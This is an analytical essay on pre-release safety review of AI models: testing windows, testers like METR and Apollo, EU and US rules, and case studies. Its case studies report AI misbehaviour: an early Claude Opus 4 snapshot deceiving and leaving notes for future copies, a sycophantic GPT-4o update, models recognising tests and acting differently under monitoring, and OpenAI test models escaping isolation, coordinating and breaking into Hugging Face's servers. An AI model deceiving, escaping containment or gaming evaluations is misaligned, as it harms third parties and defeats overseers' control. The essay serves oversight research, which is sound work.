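The simplest argument for releasing AI models quickly is that users go without a better tool while testers work. Estimating this harm would require much the same terms as Whitney and Schneider used: how many people would use the model for something important, how much better it would serve them, and how many would switch to it. People waiting for a new model still have the old one, so they lose only the improvement, whereas most heart patients before ISIS-2 got no clot-dissolving drug at all. There appears to be no published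 estimate of that loss for any model held back for testing.

The case for speed is stronger when a model can find flaws in software, because the software's owners can then fix them before criminals break in. But a public release also gives criminals the model. Suppose it finds a flaw within a day and the fix takes 30 days to reach most computers. If everyone gets the model at once, attackers have about a month to use the flaw, but giving defenders the model a month earlier would remove most of that time. Delaying the public release could therefore be safer than not delaying it if trusted partners get early access, which a US order provides for. Developers can count the flaws a model finds, but the harm from delay depends on how many of those flaws attackers would have found and used in the meantime, and that does not seem to have been measured either.

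Competition also limits what a delay can achieve. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model three weeks from now, holding one back for six weeks postpones the danger by only three. OpenAI's April 2025 framework says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that it announces the change and stays more protective than the rival. Release dates are public, so researchers could measure how often a delayed model is overtaken. It would be much harder to show that users came to more harm as a result. A rival's release is no reason to hurry when the company's own model has a defect, especially if people will be able to download the model and the company can't take it back.

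## How long are AI models reviewed before release, and by whom?

Developers do most of the safety testing of AI models themselves, and they seldom publish how long it takes. Outside testers usually get between a few days and four weeks with a model before its release. No US federal law requires a developer to wait for the outside testers' results.

### How a developer decides

OpenAI has described its internal review in some detail. Anthropic and Google DeepMind use broadly similar frameworks, in which a model needs stronger safeguards once it reaches a certain level of dangerous ability.

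The review starts from a list of harms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes the risk that a model materially contributes to an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The company sorts such risks into cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. The framework then describes rising tiers of ability. A model in the top tier for cyberattacks could find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

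Staff use automated test scores as proxies for these abilities. Some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a new tier, but a high score doesn't prove that it has. OpenAI may therefore add evidence that takes longer to gather, such as red-teaming, in which human experts try to draw out dangerous behaviour. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold when it could not rule this out. It also regards a one-time test result as a minimum estimate of a model's abilities, since users may later get more out of the model with better tools.

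OpenAI is still working out how to assess the risk of manipulation, and it expects monitoring after release to be more useful than testing before it. A longer review would not help much with a harm that reviewers have no good test for.

Staff also test the safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, describes tests in which other AI models wrote prompts to trick Astra into giving dangerous help. Half of the prompts in each test came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so Astra could not pass just by recognising tricks it had already seen.

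OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders who advise on safeguards, takes its recommendation to the company's top leadership. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model with "High" ability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model with "Critical" ability needs such safeguards during development. The company also records why it finds the remaining risk acceptable and what could later undermine that judgement.

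Reaching a threshold does not by itself stop a release. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. It released Astra two days later, with stronger safeguards. OpenAI had already warned in August that Astra might reach that level, so the review lasted longer than those two days.

GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, also reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It was the first model OpenAI released with High ability in AI self-improvement, according to the system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, credited OpenAI for admitting this but did not expect its extra monitoring and alignment checks to be enough "if it mattered most".

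#### Who can stop a release?

OpenAI's leadership and its board's Safety and Security Committee can each stop a release. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured the committee's power to do so when they accepted the company's restructuring in October 2025. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members are closest to the evidence, can only advise. A hospital's ethics board also belongs to the institution it oversees, but US rules don't let the hospital's management approve a study that the board has rejected.

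Little is known about how long internal review takes. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 in June 2026, it said it had spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses and strengthening the system. That doesn't show how many people worked on it, or how much of the time they spent testing rather than waiting for a new version or a decision.

### The review before staff use

A review just before release comes too late to prevent some harms. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their isolation during an internal test of hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI did not plan to release the model mainly responsible, a research model, so a release review would not have covered it.

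In November, OpenAI set out a longer sequence of checks in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a new model begins in isolated research systems, moves on to everyday use by staff, and only then reaches the public. Before each move, the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review. The Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and the board's committee oversees them.

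Letting staff use a new model is a large step because it gives the model access to the internet and to OpenAI's internal messages, source code and parts of its infrastructure. OpenAI first tests the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Some tests check for particular failures, such as getting round a security restriction. In others, OpenAI replays records of staff using its coding assistant to see what the new model does in the same situations. It replayed more than 54,000 such tasks for GPT-6 Astra.

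In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, writes that Astra had to pass an alignment test before broader use inside the company. OpenAI also restricted Astra's use for an initial period and paused any work with it that did not meet the new requirements.

Before public release, staff run more safety tests and review the warnings that monitoring raised during internal use. Outside organisations also test the most capable models. Internal use gives reviewers evidence that a short test cannot, because some problems may appear only after weeks of ordinary work. But it also exposes the company to a model that is still under review.

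OpenAI has also begun to use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and feedback. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft would be hard.

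A safety case could change what happens when reviewers run out of time. If a developer lets a model proceed unless testers find a problem, an unfinished review favours approval, as it does with patent examiners. If the developer requires good evidence of safety first, as the FDA does, an unfinished review is a reason to wait. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI may stop training or hold back a release when the evidence falls short. OpenAI still writes the safety case and decides whether it is good enough.

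### What outside testers get

A few organisations do most of the published outside testing. METR, a non-profit, measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research looks for deception, and SecureBio tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models for their governments.

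These testers mostly depend on the developer's cooperation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models since March 2023. Twelve came from partnerships with developers, and the other three covered Chinese models without the companies' involvement. METR accepts model access and free usage but takes no payment for this work. Unlike a commercial ethics board, it therefore has no paying client to please, but it could still lose access.

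For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to the final version of the model and another version without its usual safeguards. The second version matters because testers can't tell whether a model could do a dangerous task if it refuses to try. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI answered a questionnaire and advised METR on how to set up the tests.

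In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its public summary. METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the work as "robust formal oversight".

#### Access, testing and the time left to act

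The number of days between a tester's first access and the model's release overstates how long the tester worked. METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release and evaluated it for three weeks. OpenAI had six days before the release to respond to METR's preliminary results.

The table separates these intervals, with a dash where no dates are documented. Some dates come from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) and from METR's note on GPT-4.5, in which METR reports getting an earlier version of the model a week before release. Most of the others come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list of quotations from system cards and testers' reports. An AI model compiled that list and a person checked only parts of it, so its figures are less certain.

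| Model and release | Tester | First access to release | Testing | Results, or end of testing, to release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 9 days | 6 days | 3 days | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | up to 7 days | – | METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 28 days | 3 weeks | 6 days | METR, miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK institute | 7 days | under 7 days | – | miclchen |
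| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 15 days | 2 weeks | 5 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK institute | at least 11 days | 8 days | about 4 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK institute | – | 3 working days | – | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | – | 8 days | – | miclchen |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio | 22 days | 18 days | 4 days | SecureBio |

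The testing periods in the table don't get steadily shorter. METR had GPT-4.5 for only a week in early 2025, and SecureBio had GPT-6.2 Astra for more than three weeks in late 2026. The testers also do different work, and a set of biology questions may take less time than a series of long programming tasks. The table can't show what is typical, because many developers and testers publish no dates. METR's summary of its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, gives none.

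Even the periods in the testing column can be longer than the time spent testing. The US centre had a one-week window for Claude Opus 4.5, which included "at least 2–3 days of red-teaming". Apollo received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before release but has indicated that it had less time than that for testing. It gave no formal assessment.

The version reviewers test matters as much as the number of days they have. SecureBio first got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26 and sent preliminary findings four days later. It received updated release candidates on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13. It had 18 days with some version of the model but only a week with the versions closest to the public release. The early findings were still useful, because they reached OpenAI 18 days before release and led it to correct a weakness in how the model refused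 dangerous requests.

Most of these windows include much less waiting than a typical ethics review. The hypothetical review in the first section included 40 days of queueing that could be removed, but METR spent three of its four weeks with GPT-5 on testing. A developer that halved such a window would also have to cut testing, unless the testers could do the same work faster.

### Why a week of access can be less than a week of testing

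In *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, July 2026), some testers said they now had far less time before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. The table covers too few models and testers to confirm or refute this. The testers also said that several of them often share one connection to the model and that the developer limits how much they can use it, so they can lose time within the review period that the dates don't show.

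Suppose four testers share a connection equally, and one of them would need five days to finish its tests if it had the connection to itself. In a seven-day window, it would finish only 35% of them. Its staff would spend much of the week waiting for the model, although the published record would show a week of testing. Doubling the connection's limit would allow as much extra testing as adding a second week.

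Preparing a good test also takes time and money. Many models now score so highly on routine hacking tests that the results no longer distinguish between them. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder test based on serious software flaws that nobody had published. Canal said one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for them. Buying 20 of them for a test would therefore cost $1 million to $2 million, before anyone ran the test on a model.

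Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said the windows are short and access is limited because developers cooperate voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Chan told Axios. This is the reverse of ordinary regulation, in which the applicant needs the reviewer's approval. A tester who demands another two weeks risks losing access to the next model.

Some testers think they should start much earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo, argues that release is no longer the most important barrier, because a capable model with the wrong aims could do harm during training or internal tests. The Hugging Face break-in supports that argument. METR adds that traditional testing before release does not give outsiders the deep access to a company's internal systems that they need to check whether a model has learned to evade monitoring.

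OpenAI has started to offer access of this kind. On November 16, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would begin to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They work in a secure environment on the company's premises, with rules for settling disputes, declaring conflicts of interest and publishing results. The number of days they have before a release could matter less, because they would already know the company's systems. The program is still a pilot, and OpenAI chose the assessors.

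### What the official rules require

The European Union has the clearest standard for testing time. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI describes how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. For most serious risks and most kinds of test, the code recommends at least 20 business days of testing, according to the extract in miclchen's list. AEF-1, a standard for independent assessments, says testers often need at least 20 business days for substantially new systems.

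The code recommends a minimum of 20 business days, or four weeks, but allows exceptions and sets no maximum. METR had access to GPT-5 for exactly four weeks, though its testing took only about 15 working days. Every other window in the table was shorter than four weeks. This doesn't prove that the developers ignored the code, because their own staff may have tested the models for much longer.

No EU official has to approve a model before its release, but under the AI Act the European Commission can later demand that the company restrict or withdraw it. That power gives companies a reason to test properly beforehand, although withdrawal can't undo harm that has already happened and does little once people have downloaded the model.

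In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 provides for voluntary government testing, some of it classified, for up to 30 days, with no minimum. Even in a short window, government testers can contribute secret knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks that private testers lack. But the order gives the government no power to block a release.

The government can still influence a release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that the company showed officials its plans and the models' abilities, and at their request began with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners on June 26. The flagship model went live on July 9, according to Callahan in *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway*, so general release came 13 days after the preview began. Callahan writes that the government "cleared" the model, but the scheme is voluntary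 and involves no formal clearance, and the system card describes only a request.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, issue a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Because the framework is public, outsiders can see when a company falls short of it. The law sets no minimum or maximum testing time and does not let officials block a release.

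OpenAI now says it wants stricter rules. Lehane wrote in September that frontier developers "largely set their own rules" and called for mandatory national requirements, including independent assessments. The company also endorsed two Californian bills. One, SB 813, would create a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks, and the other would set standards for AI auditors. The legislature had passed both and was sending them to the governor. Such laws could make testers less dependent on developers' goodwill, particularly if they also guaranteed a minimum amount of access.

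Congress is considering three proposals that would go further, described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The third proposal is Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. None of the three is law, so none guarantees testers any time today.

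If Congress does require approval, much will depend on what happens when the regulator runs out of time. The model could be approved automatically, as happens with some other licences, or it could have to wait. Automatic approval would let a developer benefit from an understaffed regulator, while having to wait would give it a reason to support hiring more reviewers. AI companies might pay for those reviewers, as drug companies do, but tying the money to a deadline could lead to last-minute approvals, as it has at the FDA.

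## What have AI pre-release checks caught and missed, and did time decide it?

Developers and testers have described a handful of AI safety checks in enough detail to show what the testers found and how the developer responded. Time clearly decided the outcome of one, in which Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. In most of the others, somebody saw the problem, or a sign of it, early enough to act, and the outcome depended on whether they acted.

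### Apollo's warning about Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo to test an early version saved partway through training. Apollo gave the model invented tasks, most of which told it to pursue a goal "at any cost", and watched for sabotage and deception.

Anthropic's report on the Claude 4 models includes Apollo's summary of its findings. Apollo found that the snapshot it tested engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. The snapshot forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself, and sometimes kept up the deception when questioned. Apollo thought these efforts would probably have failed in practice, but advised against deploying the model "either internally or externally".

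Anthropic's staff had noticed much the same behaviour. They attributed most of it to the snapshot's readiness to obey harmful instructions, which they found was partly because they had accidentally left out the training examples that dealt with such instructions. Fixing the problem took several changes to the training, and the final model obeyed harmful instructions of this kind only very rarely.

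Apollo's warning counts as a catch, although Anthropic might well have fixed the model without it. The timing of Apollo's tests probably mattered more than their length, because Anthropic could still retrain the model. But nobody reran those tests on the final version. Anthropic inferred from similar tests of its own that the model now behaved roughly like others already in use. A few more days might have let Apollo confirm the fix, but lack of time may not be why it didn't.

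### Three months of attacks and repairs

In May 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began attacking the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's models from helping to make biological weapons. It continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, in July and GPT-5 in August. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are general ways around a model's safety rules. OpenAI fixed what they found, and the testers then attacked again. The two teams met about once a week.

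The testers filed more than a dozen detailed reports, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). They had a version of the model without some of its usual restraints, they could read the reasoning of the models that monitor users, and OpenAI did not ban their accounts. Such access raises k in the detection curve from the first section, so each day of testing finds more. By the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and they set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary attacker.

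The extra time was useful here because testers needed another round to attack the repaired safeguards. With only a week, they might have found the first few flaws but not checked the repairs. OpenAI also reports more than 5,000 hours of other testing of its biological safeguards, or about 125 working weeks for one person. This is one of the few published figures for how long AI reviewers spend examining a system.

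The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had early access to ChatGPT Agent and then attacked the released product. It found two security flaws that its testers at first thought no attacker could use. After more analysis, they combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. The attack could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

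A tester with a deadline might have recorded those flaws as harmless. More testing time before release could have exposed the danger before any customer used the product, but the centre found it without delaying the release, by continuing to test afterwards. Testing after release works only when the developer can still repair every copy.

OpenAI concludes that continuing collaborations can achieve more than one-off tests before release. The company was describing its own success, but the testers broadly agree. AISI welcomed the accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published, and NIST, the US agency that includes the centre, credited the centre's work with "concrete security improvements". Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes a similar arrangement, in which both governments' testers attacked several versions of the company's misuse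 filters before release.

As safeguards improve, testers need longer to break them. The time that the UK institute's experts took to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, according to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. If the average rose from 10 minutes to 400, the chance of finding a jailbreak in one eight-hour day would fall from near certainty to 70% on the detection curve, but three days of testing would bring it to 97%. Another 40-fold improvement would raise the average to about 33 working days, longer than any outside testing period in the previous section's table.

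### The update that flattered its users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an updated GPT-4o model to ChatGPT users. Its responses flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the update passed. Automated tests of its abilities and behaviour generally looked good. Safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user could do. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the experienced staff who tested it in conversation felt its behaviour was slightly off, and some were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. No test in the release process measured flattery, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The company weighed the testers' unease against good scores and satisfied users,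 and released the update.

By Sunday, April 27, two days after it completed the release, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, a process that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's account does not say how long the testing lasted, but a longer user trial might only have strengthened the case for release. The trial relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had also begun to use such ratings in training, and it thinks they probably helped make the model flattering. The trial therefore measured something close to what the training had rewarded, and running it for longer would have given a more precise estimate of how much users liked flattery.

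Extra time could have helped the uneasy testers more. They might have needed only a few days to write a hundred prompts in which a user proposes something foolish, then count how often the old and new versions agreed with the user. But somebody would have had to decide that their unease justified a delay. OpenAI later called the release "the wrong call". It promised to add tests for flattery and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when the scores look good. Giving weight to testers' judgement is probably the more important change, because existing tests won't cover the next unexpected problem either.

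### When Apollo ran out of time

Apollo received one snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and another on January 26. Anthropic released the model on February 5. In preliminary tests, Apollo found no flagrant misalignment, but the model often said that it seemed to be in a test, which makes its good behaviour weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

Apollo gave no formal assessment because it decided that it could not learn much without substantial further experiments, which it expected to take significant time to develop. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) includes this explanation, which Apollo helped write, and says readers should not treat the testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

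This is the clearest published case of time limiting a review. The testers knew what kind of work was missing and did not expect to finish it quickly. Still, a few more days might have changed nothing, because Apollo needed time to design new experiments as well as run them. It could have done some of the design before it had access to the model, if it had known what it would find.

Apollo at least disclosed the gap. A tester that wanted to keep a developer's goodwill might have reported only that it had found nothing alarming, which would have been true but misleading. Anthropic released the model without Apollo's opinion, relying on its own tests and those of other outside groups.

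Anthropic's own staff were also short of time. They used Opus 4.6 extensively to repair the software that tested it and to analyse the results. A model with hidden aims could in principle have distorted its own evaluation. Anthropic did not think this was a significant risk, partly because it had found no evidence of such aims. That reasoning is somewhat circular if the model helped to run the tests that looked for them. The company also warned that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. More time would help here, because staff could check the code themselves.

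Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to release the model, but argued in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the company's review process was breaking down and might not reach the right decision about releasing a more capable successor.

### Models that recognise a test

The UK institute spent three working days testing an early snapshot of Opus 4.6. It put the model in simulated jobs inside an AI company to see whether it would sabotage safety research, and found no sabotage. The model's output mentioned that it might be in a test in 2.3% of the interactions, compared with about 11% for two earlier Claude models.

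Opus 4.6 voiced less suspicion in these tasks even though it was better than the earlier models at spotting tests. When the institute showed it a real conversation and a simulated one and asked which was the test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5 and 62% for Sonnet 4.5. Guessing would give 50%. A tester who looked only for spoken suspicion would have wrongly concluded that the tests had become harder to spot.

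More testing can partly make up for a model's ability to recognise tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises no tests, 300 trials have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. Opus 4.6 identified about 45% of tests when the institute asked it about single conversations. If the model recognises tests at that rate, the chance falls to 81%, and the tester needs about 250 more trials to get back to 95%. If it recognises 99% of tests, the tester needs 30,000 trials, and if it recognises all of them, no number of trials is enough.

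The institute's testers also acknowledged that a model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or wait until it was confident that nobody would catch it. More trials help detect rare sabotage, but they don't help with a model that waits.

Testers then need more realistic tests or a way to look inside the model. Anthropic reran its behaviour tests on Opus 4.6 while trying to suppress the internal signals the model produces when it recognises a test. Such methods take a lot of research, so testers usually need them ready before a review begins.

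In December 2026 the UK institute published broader evidence on how easily people can oversee AI agents. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that allow a monitor to catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Monitors commonly read an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and can better control what they write when told to. Models also sometimes behave differently when monitored, according to 凤凰网's account of the findings, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). When they do, a longer test under the same monitor would only record more unrepresentative behaviour.

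### Tests that models already pass

Opus 4.6 scored about 100% on Cybench, one of Anthropic's standard sets of hacking exercises. Anthropic concluded that its existing hacking tests could no longer track its models' progress, and its staff had seen signs of abilities that the tests did not capture. Another month of testing on the same exercises would produce about the same score.

Anthropic had a similar difficulty deciding whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. The model did well enough on most automated tests that the tests could no longer rule this out. The company relied mainly on its staff's judgement, including a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 believed the model could fully do the job with the supporting software then available or expected soon. They knew the work well, but they were also employed by the company that wanted to release the model.

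In one automated test, experimental supporting software more than doubled the model's performance. Results therefore depend partly on how much effort testers put into getting the best out of a model. More time helps with that and with writing harder questions, but testers have to do most of this work before a model arrives. An extra week of review will not help much if nobody has funded a new test in the previous year.

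High scores can also overstate how well models handle unfamiliar problems. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco, told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a test, developers may be training their models on it.

### The break-in during a safety test

Running a test for longer can itself be dangerous. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 happened while OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws, to decide what safeguards they needed. One test had 898 tasks, including 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. The company meant each copy of a model to work alone and without internet access.

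Some copies found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, then looked for answers on other companies' systems. On July 11 they broke into Hugging Face's servers. Of the tasks they discussed in their messages, 93% were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Some copies refused to take part, and others had doubts but continued after another copy messaged them to go ahead.

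OpenAI had signs of trouble more than six weeks before its models broke into Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams saw messages and forbidden internet access in late May. The people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. They repaired the system, and the tests resumed. A security alert exposed the activity on July 19, eight days after the break-in, and OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21.

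OpenAI had monitors that it was not running on these tests. It later found that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The tests also left out protections that customers' versions have. When OpenAI later gave a model the ordinary ChatGPT instructions and software, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the test could fall more than 100-fold.

More testing time would not have prevented this, and it could have made things worse. The copies most responsible were those that reasoned an extremely large amount about their tasks. Stopping the tests in May could have helped, but only if someone had used the pause to learn what the models were doing. OpenAI stopped in July to rebuild part of its system, but the models found a new way out within days.

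OpenAI has since written clearer rules about who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. When the monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The deadline is very short, but it should make testing safer because the activity stops if the reviewers run out of time.

Government testers have had similar trouble. In August the UK institute reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest hacking tests while it tightened internet access and introduced live monitoring. By October 1 it could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Until then, it could not run the paused tests on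 new models, so the lack of safe facilities reduced the time available for review.

### Should the review come before internal use?

After the break-in, Hobbhahn of Apollo wrote that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". The case supports him, since OpenAI had never planned to release the main model involved. The UK institute also sees risks emerging during development (AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026)). Apollo had already advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, even for use within Anthropic.

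Release still matters, and Hobbhahn's claim goes too far if it means otherwise. The flattering GPT-4o update did harm because many people used it. If only OpenAI's staff had used it, they would probably have found it irritating and fixed it. Release also gives criminals an ability they didn't have before. Developers therefore need both the earlier review and the later one. Hobbhahn's organisation tests models and would probably do some of the extra work, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

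Earlier review is difficult in practice because testing a model requires running it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing them. Reviewers would first have to check the isolation and monitoring, then give the model more freedom only as they gathered evidence. They would also have far more versions to examine, since a developer saves many snapshots for each model it releases. Outside testers could not spend four weeks on every snapshot.

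Earlier review will not help if nobody has to act on the findings. OpenAI's staff noticed the forbidden internet access in May, and its testers had noticed something odd about GPT-4o. In both cases, the company had the information before the harm occurred. Apollo, too, could only advise Anthropic about Claude Opus 4. Anthropic took the problem seriously, but it could have released the model anyway.

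### What so few cases can support

These cases are not a representative sample of AI reviews. A developer loses little by describing a flaw it has fixed, and may gain some credit for it. Flaws that testers missed and nobody has yet exploited go unrecorded, and the misses that become public are mostly those that users or victims notice quickly, like the GPT-4o update. The published cases therefore probably make pre-release checks look more effective than they are, and they contain very little evidence about harms that take months to appear.

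They also lack a comparison group. Nobody gave a second team three more weeks with Opus 4.6, or asked one to test OpenAI's biological safeguards in three days, so any claim about what more time would have changed is a judgement. That judgement is fairly well supported for Opus 4.6, because the testers explained what they could not do. It is much less well supported for GPT-4o, where another week might have let the uneasy testers work out what was bothering them.

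Two of the failures prove that a check can go wrong even with ample time. They don't show how often this happens, and a developer could not fairly cite them to justify shorter reviews. The months of work on OpenAI's safeguards and the experiments Apollo never ran both suggest that some reviews need more time.

Better evidence should be easier to get for AI than for dams or drugs. A developer can copy a model exactly, so it could give the same version to several teams, allow each a different amount of time, and compare what they find.

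## Which ways of speeding up AI review are likely to be safe?

Developers and regulators have at least eight ways to shorten an AI review. No published experiment has compared how many flaws testers miss with each method. The best clues are what each one removes from the review and what happened when ethics boards, environmental agencies or drug regulators tried something similar.

### Starting during training

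Testers who get a model during training can do much of their work before the model is finished. This shortens the wait between finishing the model and releasing it, without necessarily shortening the testing. It also leaves time to fix problems. For example, Apollo warned Anthropic about Claude Opus 4 while the company could still retrain the model.

OpenAI has already given early access to more than 100 outside testers, who had snapshots of GPT-4o from different stages of training for several months before its launch, according to the company's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. In September 2026 the company went further. 杨, in *OpenAI新举措*, reports that it will let outside organisations assess safety throughout training and evaluation, whereas it had usually brought them in only before a release.

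Early testing may miss flaws because the snapshot tested may differ from the released model. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, warns that a standard test may reveal little about a model before its later rounds of training. Suppose testers find 90% of the flaws in a snapshot, but half of the final model's flaws arise afterwards. Without further testing, they will have found only 45% of the flaws in the released version. Early testing is therefore likely to be safe if testers still have time to repeat their most important tests on the final model, which nobody did with Apollo's tests.

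### More testers, computing power and access

Adding capacity mainly removes waiting, as in the invented review in the first section. It should work well for AI too, because testers often share a limited connection to the model. Extra computing power also allows repeated trials, which testers need if a model misbehaves rarely. It helps less with designing new experiments, which Apollo lacked time to do for Claude Opus 4.6.

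Good testers are harder to find than computers. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes a shortage of experts who both know a dangerous field well and can draw out a model's full abilities. More money is now available to train and hire them. In August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in commitments, raised over six months, and Anthropic is bringing in testers from the consulting firm Accenture. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund. A tester paid by the fund would have less reason to please any one company than a commercial ethics board has to please its client.

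Deeper access can also save time. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that testers need fewer samples to measure a model's performance if they can see the probabilities it gives to possible next words. But access and time can't fully replace each other. Testers need time to use the access they are given, and more days of questioning would do little to reveal flaws that are very hard to find from a model's answers alone, such as a secret trigger for bad behaviour.

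### Common formats and shared results

A standard format saves time that testers and developers would otherwise spend negotiating. The AEF-1 standard requires that testers have enough access for whatever they are assessing. According to Charnock and colleagues, it also recommends giving them the model's standing instructions, relevant information about its training, the developer's own results and any known weaknesses. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, Transluce, SecureBio and RAND among the founders of the forum behind AEF-1, and says the European AI Office has endorsed the standard's key provisions.

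US hospital sites that used the standard SMART IRB agreement were slower than the others, which is a reason not to expect too much from standard agreements. AI may be an easier case because a handful of testers deal repeatedly with the same few developers, so they could settle most of the terms once.

Sharing results would save more time than sharing a format, but an error in one set of tests would then affect every reviewer who relied on it, just as a single ethics board's mistake affects every hospital. The Frontier Model Forum reports that repeating a developer's tests often exposes problems, such as faulty scoring or results that change when a question is slightly reworded. Testers should therefore share their questions, raw answers and scoring rules, and use the time they save to look for different problems.

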